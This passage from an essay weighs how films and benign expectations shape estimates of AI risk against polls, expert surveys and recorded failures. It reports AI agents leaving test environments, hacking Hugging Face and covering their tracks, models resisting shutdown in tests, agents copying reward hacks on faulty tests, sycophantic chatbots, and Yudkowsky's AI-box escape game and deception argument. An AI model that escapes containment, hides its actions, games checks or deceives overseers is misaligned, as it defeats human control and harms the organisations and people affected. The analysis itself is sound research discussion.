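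Roser fairly concludes from the 73% that most Americans believe there is a risk, but their concern doesn't show how likely they think it is. One person may be very concerned about a 2% chance of extinction because the stakes are so high. Another may put the chance at 20% and feel little concern because they expect it to take 150 years. The hospital manager might well still call herself "somewhat concerned" at 5%. The poll is therefore good evidence that most Americans have not settled on the benign default, but it doesn't show whether they have overcorrected. It also can't detect postponement, because the question gave no date.

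A Politico poll of 2,064 adults came closer to asking for a probability. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. But a "moderate" risk may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, and someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while doubting that it will. The poll was also conducted online. Roser leaves out online panels that anyone can join because they can be badly biased, and if Politico's poll used one, the exact percentages deserve some caution.

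The 22% is still a rough ceiling on the share of people who have dismissed the danger entirely, since that group should include them along with people who have thought hard about the danger and people who have never connected it with a film. It is close to the 25% in the Quinnipiac poll who had little or no concern. If the benign default is common in the United States, it is probably common among roughly this quarter of the population, or it concerns failures that the pollsters didn't ask about.

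In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Pessimists outnumbered optimists on both questions, but people were somewhat more hopeful about themselves than about society, which would make sense if they judge their own future by the products they use.

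Extending present trends can also lead people to expect harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job. He imagines self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 at all hours. He is reasoning in the same way as the students with their vacuum cleaners, but the trend he describes threatens his livelihood.

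Films can't easily explain recent changes in opinion about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. Both groups could watch the same films. Politics and news are more likely causes, and the September polls followed public warnings about AI from the heads of leading companies. Some Americans may have discounted *The Terminator* years ago and then become worried again for unrelated reasons.

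The polls and the Budapest interviews are compatible. The last interview took place about a year and a half before the September polls, and the students were younger than most of the Americans polled. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found Americans more pessimistic than people in most of 32 countries about how AI will affect jobs and online disinformation. A student who expects a disaster in 150 years could also honestly tell an American pollster that future AI might threaten human survival.

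### Experts and the public

Comparing the public with people who know more about AI is another way to look for overcorrection. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" within ten years. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −100 to +100, which are not probabilities. An average of −20, for instance, corresponds to the mildest of the three answers on the "will not happen" side.

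| Within ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | +26 |
| makes society lazy | −4 | +27 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 |

The public considered the film-like outcomes much more likely than the experts did, and lost jobs and surveillance slightly less likely. If the experts are closer to the truth, this is roughly the pattern good-story bias would produce. If the public had discounted films too heavily and the experts had not, we would see the reverse.

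Part of the gap may come from how people use the scale. The public's averages were closer to the middle than the experts', perhaps because many people had no firm opinion. That tendency alone would raise the public's figure for anything the experts consider very unlikely, but it doesn't explain the result for loss of control. Experts and the public gave similar ratings to the prediction that AI will conduct international diplomacy (−31 and −26), but their averages for loss of control were on opposite sides of zero.

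Films don't have to be the explanation for that either. The gap for loneliness is even larger, and there is a considerable one for laziness, so the public may just be gloomier about what AI will do to people. (Laziness isn't entirely free of films, since one of the Budapest students took the idea from *WALL-E*.)

The experts may also have overcorrected to avoid sounding like film fans. Brauner and colleagues asked for ratings but not reasons, so we can't tell from their data which experts have studied loss of control and which find the idea embarrassing. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, and 11 of the 119 experts described their own knowledge of AI as basic. The two groups disagree most about some of the outcomes that films depict, but the comparison doesn't show which group is more mistaken.

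### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed whether people discounted films, so none can show how discounting them affects people's estimates. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups and asking all of them for the probability that, say, a hospital's AI agent will ignore a shutdown order in the next five years. The first group would answer with no mention of films. Researchers would remind the second group of HAL and the Terminator before asking, and would give the third group the same reminder but tell them not to let films influence their answer.

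A lower average in the third group than in the first would suggest overcorrection. The second group shows what the reminder does by itself. If it raises estimates, HAL has made the failure easier to imagine. If it lowers them, the mention of a film has made people discount the risk or find the question silly. The experiment would need to be much larger than most of the laboratory studies of correction. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and nearly 1,600 per group for a 2-point difference.

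The weakness of this design is that the first group, though not reminded of films, has lived with them for years. Suppose the three groups average 20%, 22% and 12%. The third group is 8 points below the first, but whether it has overcorrected depends on what people who had never encountered any AI fiction would say. If they would say 10%, the third group has removed most of the influence and stopped 2 points short. If they would say 18%, it has gone 6 points too far. The experiment would give the same three averages in both cases.

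Researchers can't solve this by recruiting people who don't watch science fiction. One of the Budapest students had never seen *The Terminator* but said it had influenced him.

Researchers could avoid the problem by asking about an invented technology, because nobody can have seen a film about it. They might describe a new coating for the inside of hospital water pipes that kills bacteria, and give all participants the same page of made-up test results. Some would also read a gripping story in which the coating poisons patients on a ward. The figures in the table are also invented.

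| Group | Average estimate that the coating will cause serious harm |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 10% |
| Test results and story | 16% |
| Test results, story and instruction to disregard it | 7% |
| Test results and instruction to disregard any fiction | 10% |

Here the first group has had no exposure to the fiction. The story added 6 points and the instruction removed 9, so people overcorrected by 3. The fourth group tests another explanation, that people take the instruction as a hint that the researchers consider the coating safe. If that group had also come down to 7%, the hint alone could explain the result. The researchers could also ask the people who read the story how many points they think it added. If those who overestimate its effect are the ones who overcorrect, that would support the flexible correction model.

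A second version of the story, in which the coating saves the ward, would test the other half of the hypothesis. People who correct for a reassuring story should raise their estimate of the risk. If they lowered it after both stories, they would be moving towards assuming the coating is harmless.

One short story about pipes is a poor substitute for 40 years of films about killer robots, so researchers would still want some evidence about AI itself. They could add a failure that films ignore, such as the slow corruption of patient records, to the questions in the first experiment. Films have probably done little to raise anyone's estimate of that risk, so if people told to discount films lowered their estimates of it, they would almost certainly be overcorrecting. The researchers should also ask for each probability over five years and over 200, because someone who only postpones the danger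 will change the first answer but not the second.

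## How films and benign expectations compare with recorded AI failures

Even a perfect pipe-coating experiment would only show whether people overcorrect for stories. Judging whether their conclusions about AI are wrong requires comparing them with the evidence. Without looking at any evidence, the hospital manager has put the chance that an agent will ignore a shutdown order within five years at 5%. For a realistic prior, she could draw on known mechanisms, test results, recorded incidents, comparable technologies and scored forecasts, though none of these gives her a figure she can copy directly.

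### What the manager could look up

A mechanism is the easiest to find. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent may resist an order to stop because stopping would keep it from finishing. It may also have learned from stories about AI to resist such orders. But training also rewards agents for following instructions, and she can't tell from the mechanism alone which habit will prevail, or how often.

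Tests do give failure rates, but only for the models and conditions tested. In the shutdown study, an instruction to allow the shutdown worked far better on some models than on others. The hospital will probably not be using any of those models in five years.

Most tests are also far too small for her question. Suppose staff stop an agent twice a day, which makes 3,650 orders in five years. If every order has the same small, independent chance of failing, her 5% implies that the agent ignores only about one order in 71,000. An agent that ignores one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, and a 97% chance of ignoring at least one order over the five years. To support 5% with tests alone, at the usual 95% level of confidence, she would need more than 200,000 of them without a single failure. (Real failures probably cluster, since one bad update can affect every later order,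 so this is only a rough guide.)

Older technologies have longer records. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer had dropped the hardware safety locks of earlier models and relied on software instead. The case is a useful warning about removing safeguards, but the manager's answer will depend heavily on which comparison she chooses. Disobedience will seem much more likely if she compares the agent to a new employee than if she compares it to a radiation machine, since no radiation machine has ever tried to bypass its off switch.

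Incidents involve real systems and real victims, but we hear only about those that someone noticed and disclosed. We also rarely know how many agents did similar work without trouble. Scored forecasts can show who has been right about AI before, but most are forecasts of progress, because checking whether a model passed a benchmark is easier than judging how dangerous it was.

### Agents that left their test environments

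In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the OpenAI agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

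The HuggingFace hack looks a lot like science fiction. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that if someone had posted the same events as a story, it "would have been dismissed as too on the nose". This is a guess about readers, and thezvi thought the incident matched earlier predictions very closely. If the guess is right, readers would have dismissed an accurate description because it resembled fiction. One of METR's investigators called the hack "an absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence and included a section on what had been surprising.

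According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), the agents hacked Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks while seeking to complete the test. Their apparent motive was much more mundane than Skynet's. The closest film is probably *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer tries to find the launch codes for real missiles so that it can finish a game. Someone who looked only for a machine that hates people or wants to survive could have missed this kind of failure.

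People also played a larger part than they do in most films. In all the incidents of this kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, staff had deliberately removed safeguards to test the limits of their models. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who adds that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. Mitchell thinks the AI was never out of control, because the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

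That is a good reason not to treat the incident as an example of an agent refusing to shut down. It is much less reassuring evidence that agents are safe, since hospital staff can also leave a safeguard off or fail to watch a screen. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

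The incident also shows how little a record can contain. The Decoder lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, but the three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In October the European Commission was still asking both companies for details, including whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisation. In early December it was still assessing their replies.

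To get a rate from these incidents, we would also need to know how many agents ran with their safeguards removed and did not escape. We can't tell from a single headline whether an agent escapes once in ten such tests or once in a million, and those are very different risks.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Few films are about a machine that cheats at its job. Researchers call this *reward hacking*: earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick it up from one another. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. They could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the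 wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some wrote in their reasoning that the earlier acceptance made the approach seem permissible. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

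Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For most of the other models, safety-testing one agent at a time would have greatly understated the problem in a team.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

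The 44% rate applies only to agents that can see another agent cheating, so it doesn't mean that 44% of all AI agents cheat, or that 44% of the manager's agents would cheat if one of them started. Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 agents, each with a task that has a faulty check. If 500 of them can see another agent cheating, Vaid's rates imply that 220 of those will cheat, along with 10 of the other 500, or 23% of the total. If only 10 can see another agent cheating, about 4 of those and 20 of the other 990 will cheat, or 2.4% of the total.

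Most real tasks don't have a check that only a cheat can pass, so the full calculation needs another factor:

share of tasks with cheating = share with a faulty check × (share exposed × 0.44 + share not exposed × 0.02)

If one task in 200 has a faulty check, and agents never cheat on the other tasks, they would cheat on about one task in 870 when half of them can see another agent's cheat, and one in 8,300 when only 1% can. The one in 200, the half and the 1% are invented because nobody seems to know the real shares. The missing denominator is the number of ordinary tasks that give an agent a reason to cheat, split by whether the agent can see another agent's cheat.

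Even with that number, the 44% might not apply elsewhere. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. But nobody had marked the cheats in the networks as accepted, and in the smaller teams that label made copying far more common. Cheating might therefore be more common in a workplace where automatic checks accept code. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and leaves open how often one arises in real use.

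The study is still good evidence that this failure mode exists and that other agents' behaviour can cause it. Exposure in the networks wasn't fully random because cheats spread from one agent to the next, but Vaid found the same pattern in several smaller experiments that controlled what the agents saw.

When the honest agents planted in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

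### Harm to chatbot users

Most of the best-known machines in films hurt people with weapons or by controlling a spaceship. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over harm they say came from conversation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged paranoia and delusions. They also argue that its flattery and imitation of human emotion build dependency. Florida had sued in June, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports another suit in November.

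These allegations present only one side's case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Even if a court found that ChatGPT had contributed to a death, we would still need to know how many people in similar distress had used it, whether it had helped any of them, and what would have happened to them without it.

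Films have explored some of the emotional risks of talking to AI. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, which eventually leaves him. A viewer who learned about AI from the film would worry about heartbreak, but might not think of a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions because agreeable answers keep people talking.

The expectation that AI will be an everyday tool with minor faults also fits this case badly, even though a chatbot is an everyday tool. Someone who expects minor faults may think of a wrong date or a bad recipe. The same product can also give an unhelpful answer to a suicidal teenager, which can look like another minor fault to someone who doesn't know what the teenager did next.

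### Three pictures of failure

The table compares recorded AI failures with what someone might expect from films or from assuming that AI is benign by default. The films are *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001*, which often come up in discussions of AI.

| | Best-known films | Benign default | Recorded by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting against instructions | Open rebellion | Rare misunderstandings | Resistance to shutdown in tests, cheating, and hacks of outside organisations |
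| Apparent motive | Survival, power or a secret mission | None, just a bug | Often completing a task or passing a check |
| What fails | One powerful machine or network | One product at a time | Single models, and groups of agents that coordinate or copy each other |
| Part people play | Victims and heroes | Users who spot the mistake | Staff who removed safeguards or left a way out |
| Harm to users | Murder or enslavement | Inconvenience | Alleged encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions |
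| Largest harm | Civilisation falls | Wasted time and money | Breached companies and alleged injuries, but no catastrophe |

The films are more accurate than the benign default on the first row and less accurate on the last. Both are inaccurate about motive, because agents have broken rules while trying to do what someone asked. The manager would therefore improve her picture of AI by dropping HAL's personality but keeping the possibility that an agent might disobey. If she drops both, she moves from the first column to the second and loses the possibility of disobedience, which the films had roughly right.

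The recorded failures don't fall halfway between the other columns, and the record is incomplete in a way that could mislead her. A company is more likely to notice a hack than a slow decline in the quality of its patient records, and journalists are more likely to report the hack. The last column may therefore look more like a film than AI failures in general do. Good-story bias can affect which real events people hear about, as well as which fictional ones.

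The absence of a catastrophe is only slightly reassuring. If the chance of one had been 2% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, there would still have been a 92% chance of seeing none. The record helps rule out the claim that models routinely try to destroy humanity, but it is much less useful for measuring a small risk that they might. It also doesn't show how large the risk will be once agents are more capable. Experts who spoke to ABC News after the summer's hacks disagreed sharply about that, and some called a catastrophe far-fetched.

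### Forecasters who expected too little

The manager's question covers five years, so she also has to guess how capable agents will become. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

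Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models reached 94% by September.

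Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and some predicted faster progress than occurred. One example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that reads partly like a story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a change that the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months. Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

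All of this concerns benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work, not failures. A model can become much better at mathematics without becoming more likely to ignore an order to stop. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that the hospital's agent in five years will be much like today's.

They are also no evidence that people underestimated AI because they discounted science fiction. Todd attributes the earlier forecasts to more ordinary mistakes, such as doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

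Ball draws nearly the opposite lesson from the industry's predictions, arguing that most have been wrong and that working in AI makes people less reliable commentators. Ball thinks an Anthropic engineer had no basis for estimating at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Ball is just as dismissive of the hope that AI could eliminate all disease in about the same time, and wants more attention given to present harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

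AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small scorecard, supports the charge. By August it listed five prominent predictions as settled, and only one, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and hit-or-miss scoring treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. That helps explain how Todd can rate company leaders fairly well. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

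Ball's objection is strongest against the engineer's 10% figure. It has no method behind it, so nobody can check it, and even a good record on benchmarks would be little evidence about extinction. But Ball's conclusions are limited in the same way, since wrong forecasts about jobs or dates don't show that warnings about failures are wrong. The summer's hacks happened regardless of what anyone had predicted about radiologists.

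Sceptics can also forecast badly. Dan Luu checked one sceptic's record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024, and its revenue grew by 22% the following year. This prediction was about business, so it is as poor a guide to AI failures as Musk's.

If the manager had raised her estimate only because an industry leader sounded worried, Ball gives her a reason to undo the increase. Like the insurer correcting for films, she would need separate evidence to go lower than her original estimate.

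## Whether to accept or reject the Terminator comparison

The hospital manager can discount HAL in private, but people who explain AI risk to others often have to address fiction aloud, because someone eventually asks whether they mean something like *The Terminator*. If they say no, they are discounting the film on the listener's behalf, and they can discount it too much, just as she can with HAL.

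### Why many speakers say no

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast The Weeds and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether it was realistic. The blogger skluug quotes her answer. Piper didn't think AI risk looked much like the film, and she thought science fiction had damaged work on the problem. She argued that people who imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns will find the whole concern ridiculous.

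Three years earlier, the podcast host Sam Harris and Yudkowsky had rejected the Terminator comparison for a different reason, in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Harris called the scenario a "cartoon fear". He accepted that some chain of events could end with armies of malicious robots, but said the real concern wasn't that machines would spontaneously turn malicious. Yudkowsky agreed that no sane person on his side of the argument expects computer chips to break the laws of physics and start wanting to hurt people. He worried that developers would try to give a powerful system one goal and end up giving it another, perhaps a pointless one such as making paperclips.

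Yudkowsky also dismissed the idea that people at Google would tell a powerful AI to make paperclips or end all war. He said they would never be that stupid, and called these scenarios "Hollywood movie plots", which need a stupid character to create conflict. Later in the conversation, he imagined a researcher using the same phrase to dismiss one of his own concerns, that an AI might deceive people, because nobody would go to the trouble of teaching it to. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would have to, because a system that understood people well enough would realize that they give more resources to a machine they believe is nice. Both ideas sound like film plots, so we have to look at the reasons for each.

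Dylan Matthews argued against the Terminator comparison in a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He described two scenarios from *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Matthews's account, people in the slower scenario gradually become irrelevant and end up as agents of the machines they built. In the more violent one, society comes to rely on AI systems that then fail, and after the breakdown some of the machines keep giving persuasive advice that people follow.

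### What Skynet wants

In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug checked the complaint about spontaneous malice against the films and concluded that Piper should have answered yes. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side. In the second, Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Neither explanation mentions hatred. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague.

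Yglesias agreed with the essay. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he treats the two explanations as slightly different failures. In the first film, people have told Skynet to eliminate threats, and it decides that everyone is a threat. In the second, people really are a threat to Skynet, because it can't achieve its goals if they switch it off.

This is a generous reading, because nobody in these scenes says what Skynet's other goals are. A viewer could easily conclude that it has an instinct to survive, which the researchers' argument doesn't require. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on a book about the danger, said on Harris's podcast, Making Sense, in 2025 that an AI without any survival instinct can still work out that it has to survive to fetch the coffee. Piper and Harris's criticism of the films is therefore mistaken, but the films do leave out the reasoning that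 makes the concern worth taking seriously.

According to skluug, the Terminator story and the concern about AI rest on the same two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that people who greatly respect intelligence doubt that a brilliant machine would pursue something worthless, while people who see AI as a lifeless tool doubt that it could become so powerful. In the films, both premises are already true, and a story is weak evidence in any case. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, recommends using such comparisons as illustrations rather than arguments.

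The essay suggests that most speakers who reject the comparison do so because the film seems silly and they don't want to seem silly too. But much of what seems silly is that an AI exterminates humanity, which many of these speakers are about to warn of. If a speaker says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes something that sounds exactly like it, listeners may think they have misunderstood or that the speaker is being evasive.

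The essay also called this kind of denial fundamentally dishonest. After criticism from readers, skluug withdrew the charge as too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective. The answer depends on which features of the film the speaker has in mind.

### Which features to discount

Time travel is the first part of the comparison that can be rejected. It drives the film's plot, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on it, and hardly anyone who asks about the film is asking about time travel.

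The speaker should drop the androids too, but this takes more explaining because some listeners think the androids are the danger. They may feel safe as long as nobody gives an AI a body. Yglesias quotes a BBC article that reassured its readers partly by saying that AI systems were a long way from being able to control one. He replies that Skynet did its damage by launching missiles, which a computer can do without arms or legs. The BBC's readers had good reason to discount the androids but not Skynet, since an AI doesn't need a body to do damage. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026, for example, had none.

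In the film, the war between people and machines is a fairly even fight because, according to skluug, there would be no film if the humans had no chance. This is an example of the good-story bias Bostrom described. People would probably lose quickly to an AI far more capable than they are, so removing the even fight makes the scenario worse. But they might not lose to a less capable AI that turned against them. Today's agents can do some things better than their operators but still depend on computers that the operators control. Anyone who says the real thing would be worse than the film should therefore first say how capable an AI they have in mind.

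Skynet's resistance to being switched off is the feature most worth keeping, since models have resisted shutdown in tests. But nobody needs to believe that those models became "self-aware" like Skynet. Skynet is also misleading because it resists openly. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson told Harris that if an AI started making too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI smarter than the person holding the gun wouldn't start by making demands.

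Yudkowsky had tried to show this with a game he called the AI-box experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer who was sure they would never release it played the guard. They talked over online chat for a couple of hours, and Yudkowsky promised to pay the guard $10 if the guard kept him in. The guard released him. A second sceptic, playing for $20, did the same. The players had agreed never to reveal what they said, so we can't tell whether Yudkowsky's approach would have worked on a guard with something real to lose. The game is better evidence that people overestimate their own firmness than that every guard would give in.

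In *The Terminator*, a single system causes a sudden disaster, which fits some researchers' fears and not others'. skluug had presented Yudkowsky and Christiano as a fair sample of the field. A commenter who had helped run a survey of prominent AI safety and governance researchers disagreed, and skluug accepted the correction. The survey covered five ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Assuming such a catastrophe occurs, the researchers gave the two scenarios most like *The Terminator* an average probability of 16% each. The other three were a slower disaster caused by AI systems doing their jobs too well (18%), deliberate misuse (17%), and a war between people that AI makes worse (15%). Answering "yes, like *Terminator*" without adding anything would therefore describe about a third of what worried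 these researchers, while answering "no" would leave that third out.

Yglesias also wants to keep the arms race in the comparison. In *Terminator 2* the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but in the third film they have only delayed it, because the military still wants such a system. He thinks this captures a real difficulty, because a country that stops building dangerous AI may hand the lead to a rival. That may be so, but whether rivals can agree on limits depends on politics and verification. A speaker who wants listeners to believe they can't should argue for that rather than rely on the film.

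Yglesias gives a sample conversation that follows most of this advice. A stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the work is about something like the Terminator. The researcher says "Basically!", explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, then describes a system that people build to defend themselves against threats, but that decides humanity is the threat.

### Milder comparisons

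Speakers who reject the Terminator comparison usually offer something less dramatic, and listeners may then picture a smaller disaster than the speaker means. This seems to have happened with Matthews's article. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that the post's wording led readers to think there would be no robot armies seizing control, and gave the article as an example. Christiano had written about AI systems that seek "influence". Matthews took this to mean the kind of influence over people that a start-up needs with investors. Christiano replied that he had meant to include control of the military, and that his more violent scenario "really is more like Terminator".

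So an article headlined as a contrast with the film understated a scenario that resembles the film. One article can't show how often this happens, and Christiano wasn't sure whether the headline's angle had caused the misunderstanding or resulted from it. But Matthews was a professional journalist who had read the scenario in order to explain it, and someone who hears only "it's not like *Terminator*" has much less information.

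Christiano still argued against emphasizing robot armies, because by the time they are killing people it is far too late to do anything. He added that people who focus on the killing tend to think safety means giving an AI a goal that rules it out, which he considers the easier part of choosing a goal. Shulman answered that readers need to understand both how things start to go wrong and where they end up. This seems right, and it suggests that a speaker can say the problem would start slowly without implying that the outcome would be mild.

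Later in the same podcast, Piper offered Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a substitute. It is a better comparison than Skynet because cigarette companies are real, and a company can do enormous harm without hating anyone, simply by pursuing profit. The comparison therefore avoids science fiction while still conveying the premise that a powerful system may not share people's goals.

The cigarette comparison is much worse at conveying the other premise. Cigarettes have killed many millions of people, but governments could still tax them, restrict advertising and take the manufacturers to court. No cigarette company could ever stop everyone else from interfering. A listener who thinks of Philip Morris will probably expect a harmful product that society eventually brings under control. If the speaker is worried about human extinction, as skluug thought Piper was, that is a milder failure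 than the one the speaker fears.

The cigarette company is a better comparison for other failures. The American states suing OpenAI allege that it made unfounded safety claims about a product that harms some of its users, and Skynet would be a bizarre comparison for that. The problem is using one comparison for all of "AI risk". One commenter pointed out that skluug had done this too, and said it would be very uncomfortable to call a biased algorithm "like *The Terminator*". skluug agreed that the essay should have said it was only about existential risks.

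### Engineers, officials and the public

Even an accurate comparison can put people off. A commenter on skluug's essay argued that busy people decide quickly whether an idea is worth their time, and that machine-learning engineers and policy staff are especially likely to dismiss one that looks silly, because their jobs select for practical interests. They may also suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug had replied that the comparison might lose some audiences and win others. The commenter accepted this but thought "no, not like *Terminator*" was much the better answer for engineers and policy staff.

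Another commenter had found the opposite in conversation. Most people easily separated the time travel and robots from the underlying concern, especially if the speaker pointed out the differences at once, and the film made the risk feel more real. This commenter had often repeated the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real worry before watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to find that it wasn't so far off. Both commenters relied on personal impressions. Someone would have to test the messages on different audiences to find out which commenter is right, and for whom.

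Which audience matters more depends on how hard the problem is to solve. If the companies building AI will solve it anyway, or if some extra academic research is enough, a speaker mainly needs to convince specialists. If it will take public spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, voters have to care, and skluug, writing in 2022, wanted a message that an average citizen could follow. Most Americans now tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so a film is less necessary to get their attention, though it may still affect what they picture and which remedies they support.

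### The asteroid films

The most encouraging precedent for using fiction is the United States' search for asteroids. skluug quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, as saying that a comet hit Jupiter, then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* "made quite a splash", and this coincided with political support for the search. The quotation omits the start of Ord's answer in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, where he says that astronomers had approached Congress and won support from both parties before the comet hit and the films came out.

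The dates support the fuller version.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Congress first asks NASA to study the danger |
| 1992 | A NASA committee proposes a search, but little happens |
| July 1994 | Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hits Jupiter, and Congress asks for a search within ten years |
| 1995 | A second committee reports, and NASA effectively rejects its recommendations |
| March 1998 | Headlines around the world warn, wrongly, that an asteroid may hit Earth in 2028 |
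| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA commits itself to finding 90% of asteroids and comets near Earth's orbit that are over 1 km wide within ten years |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |

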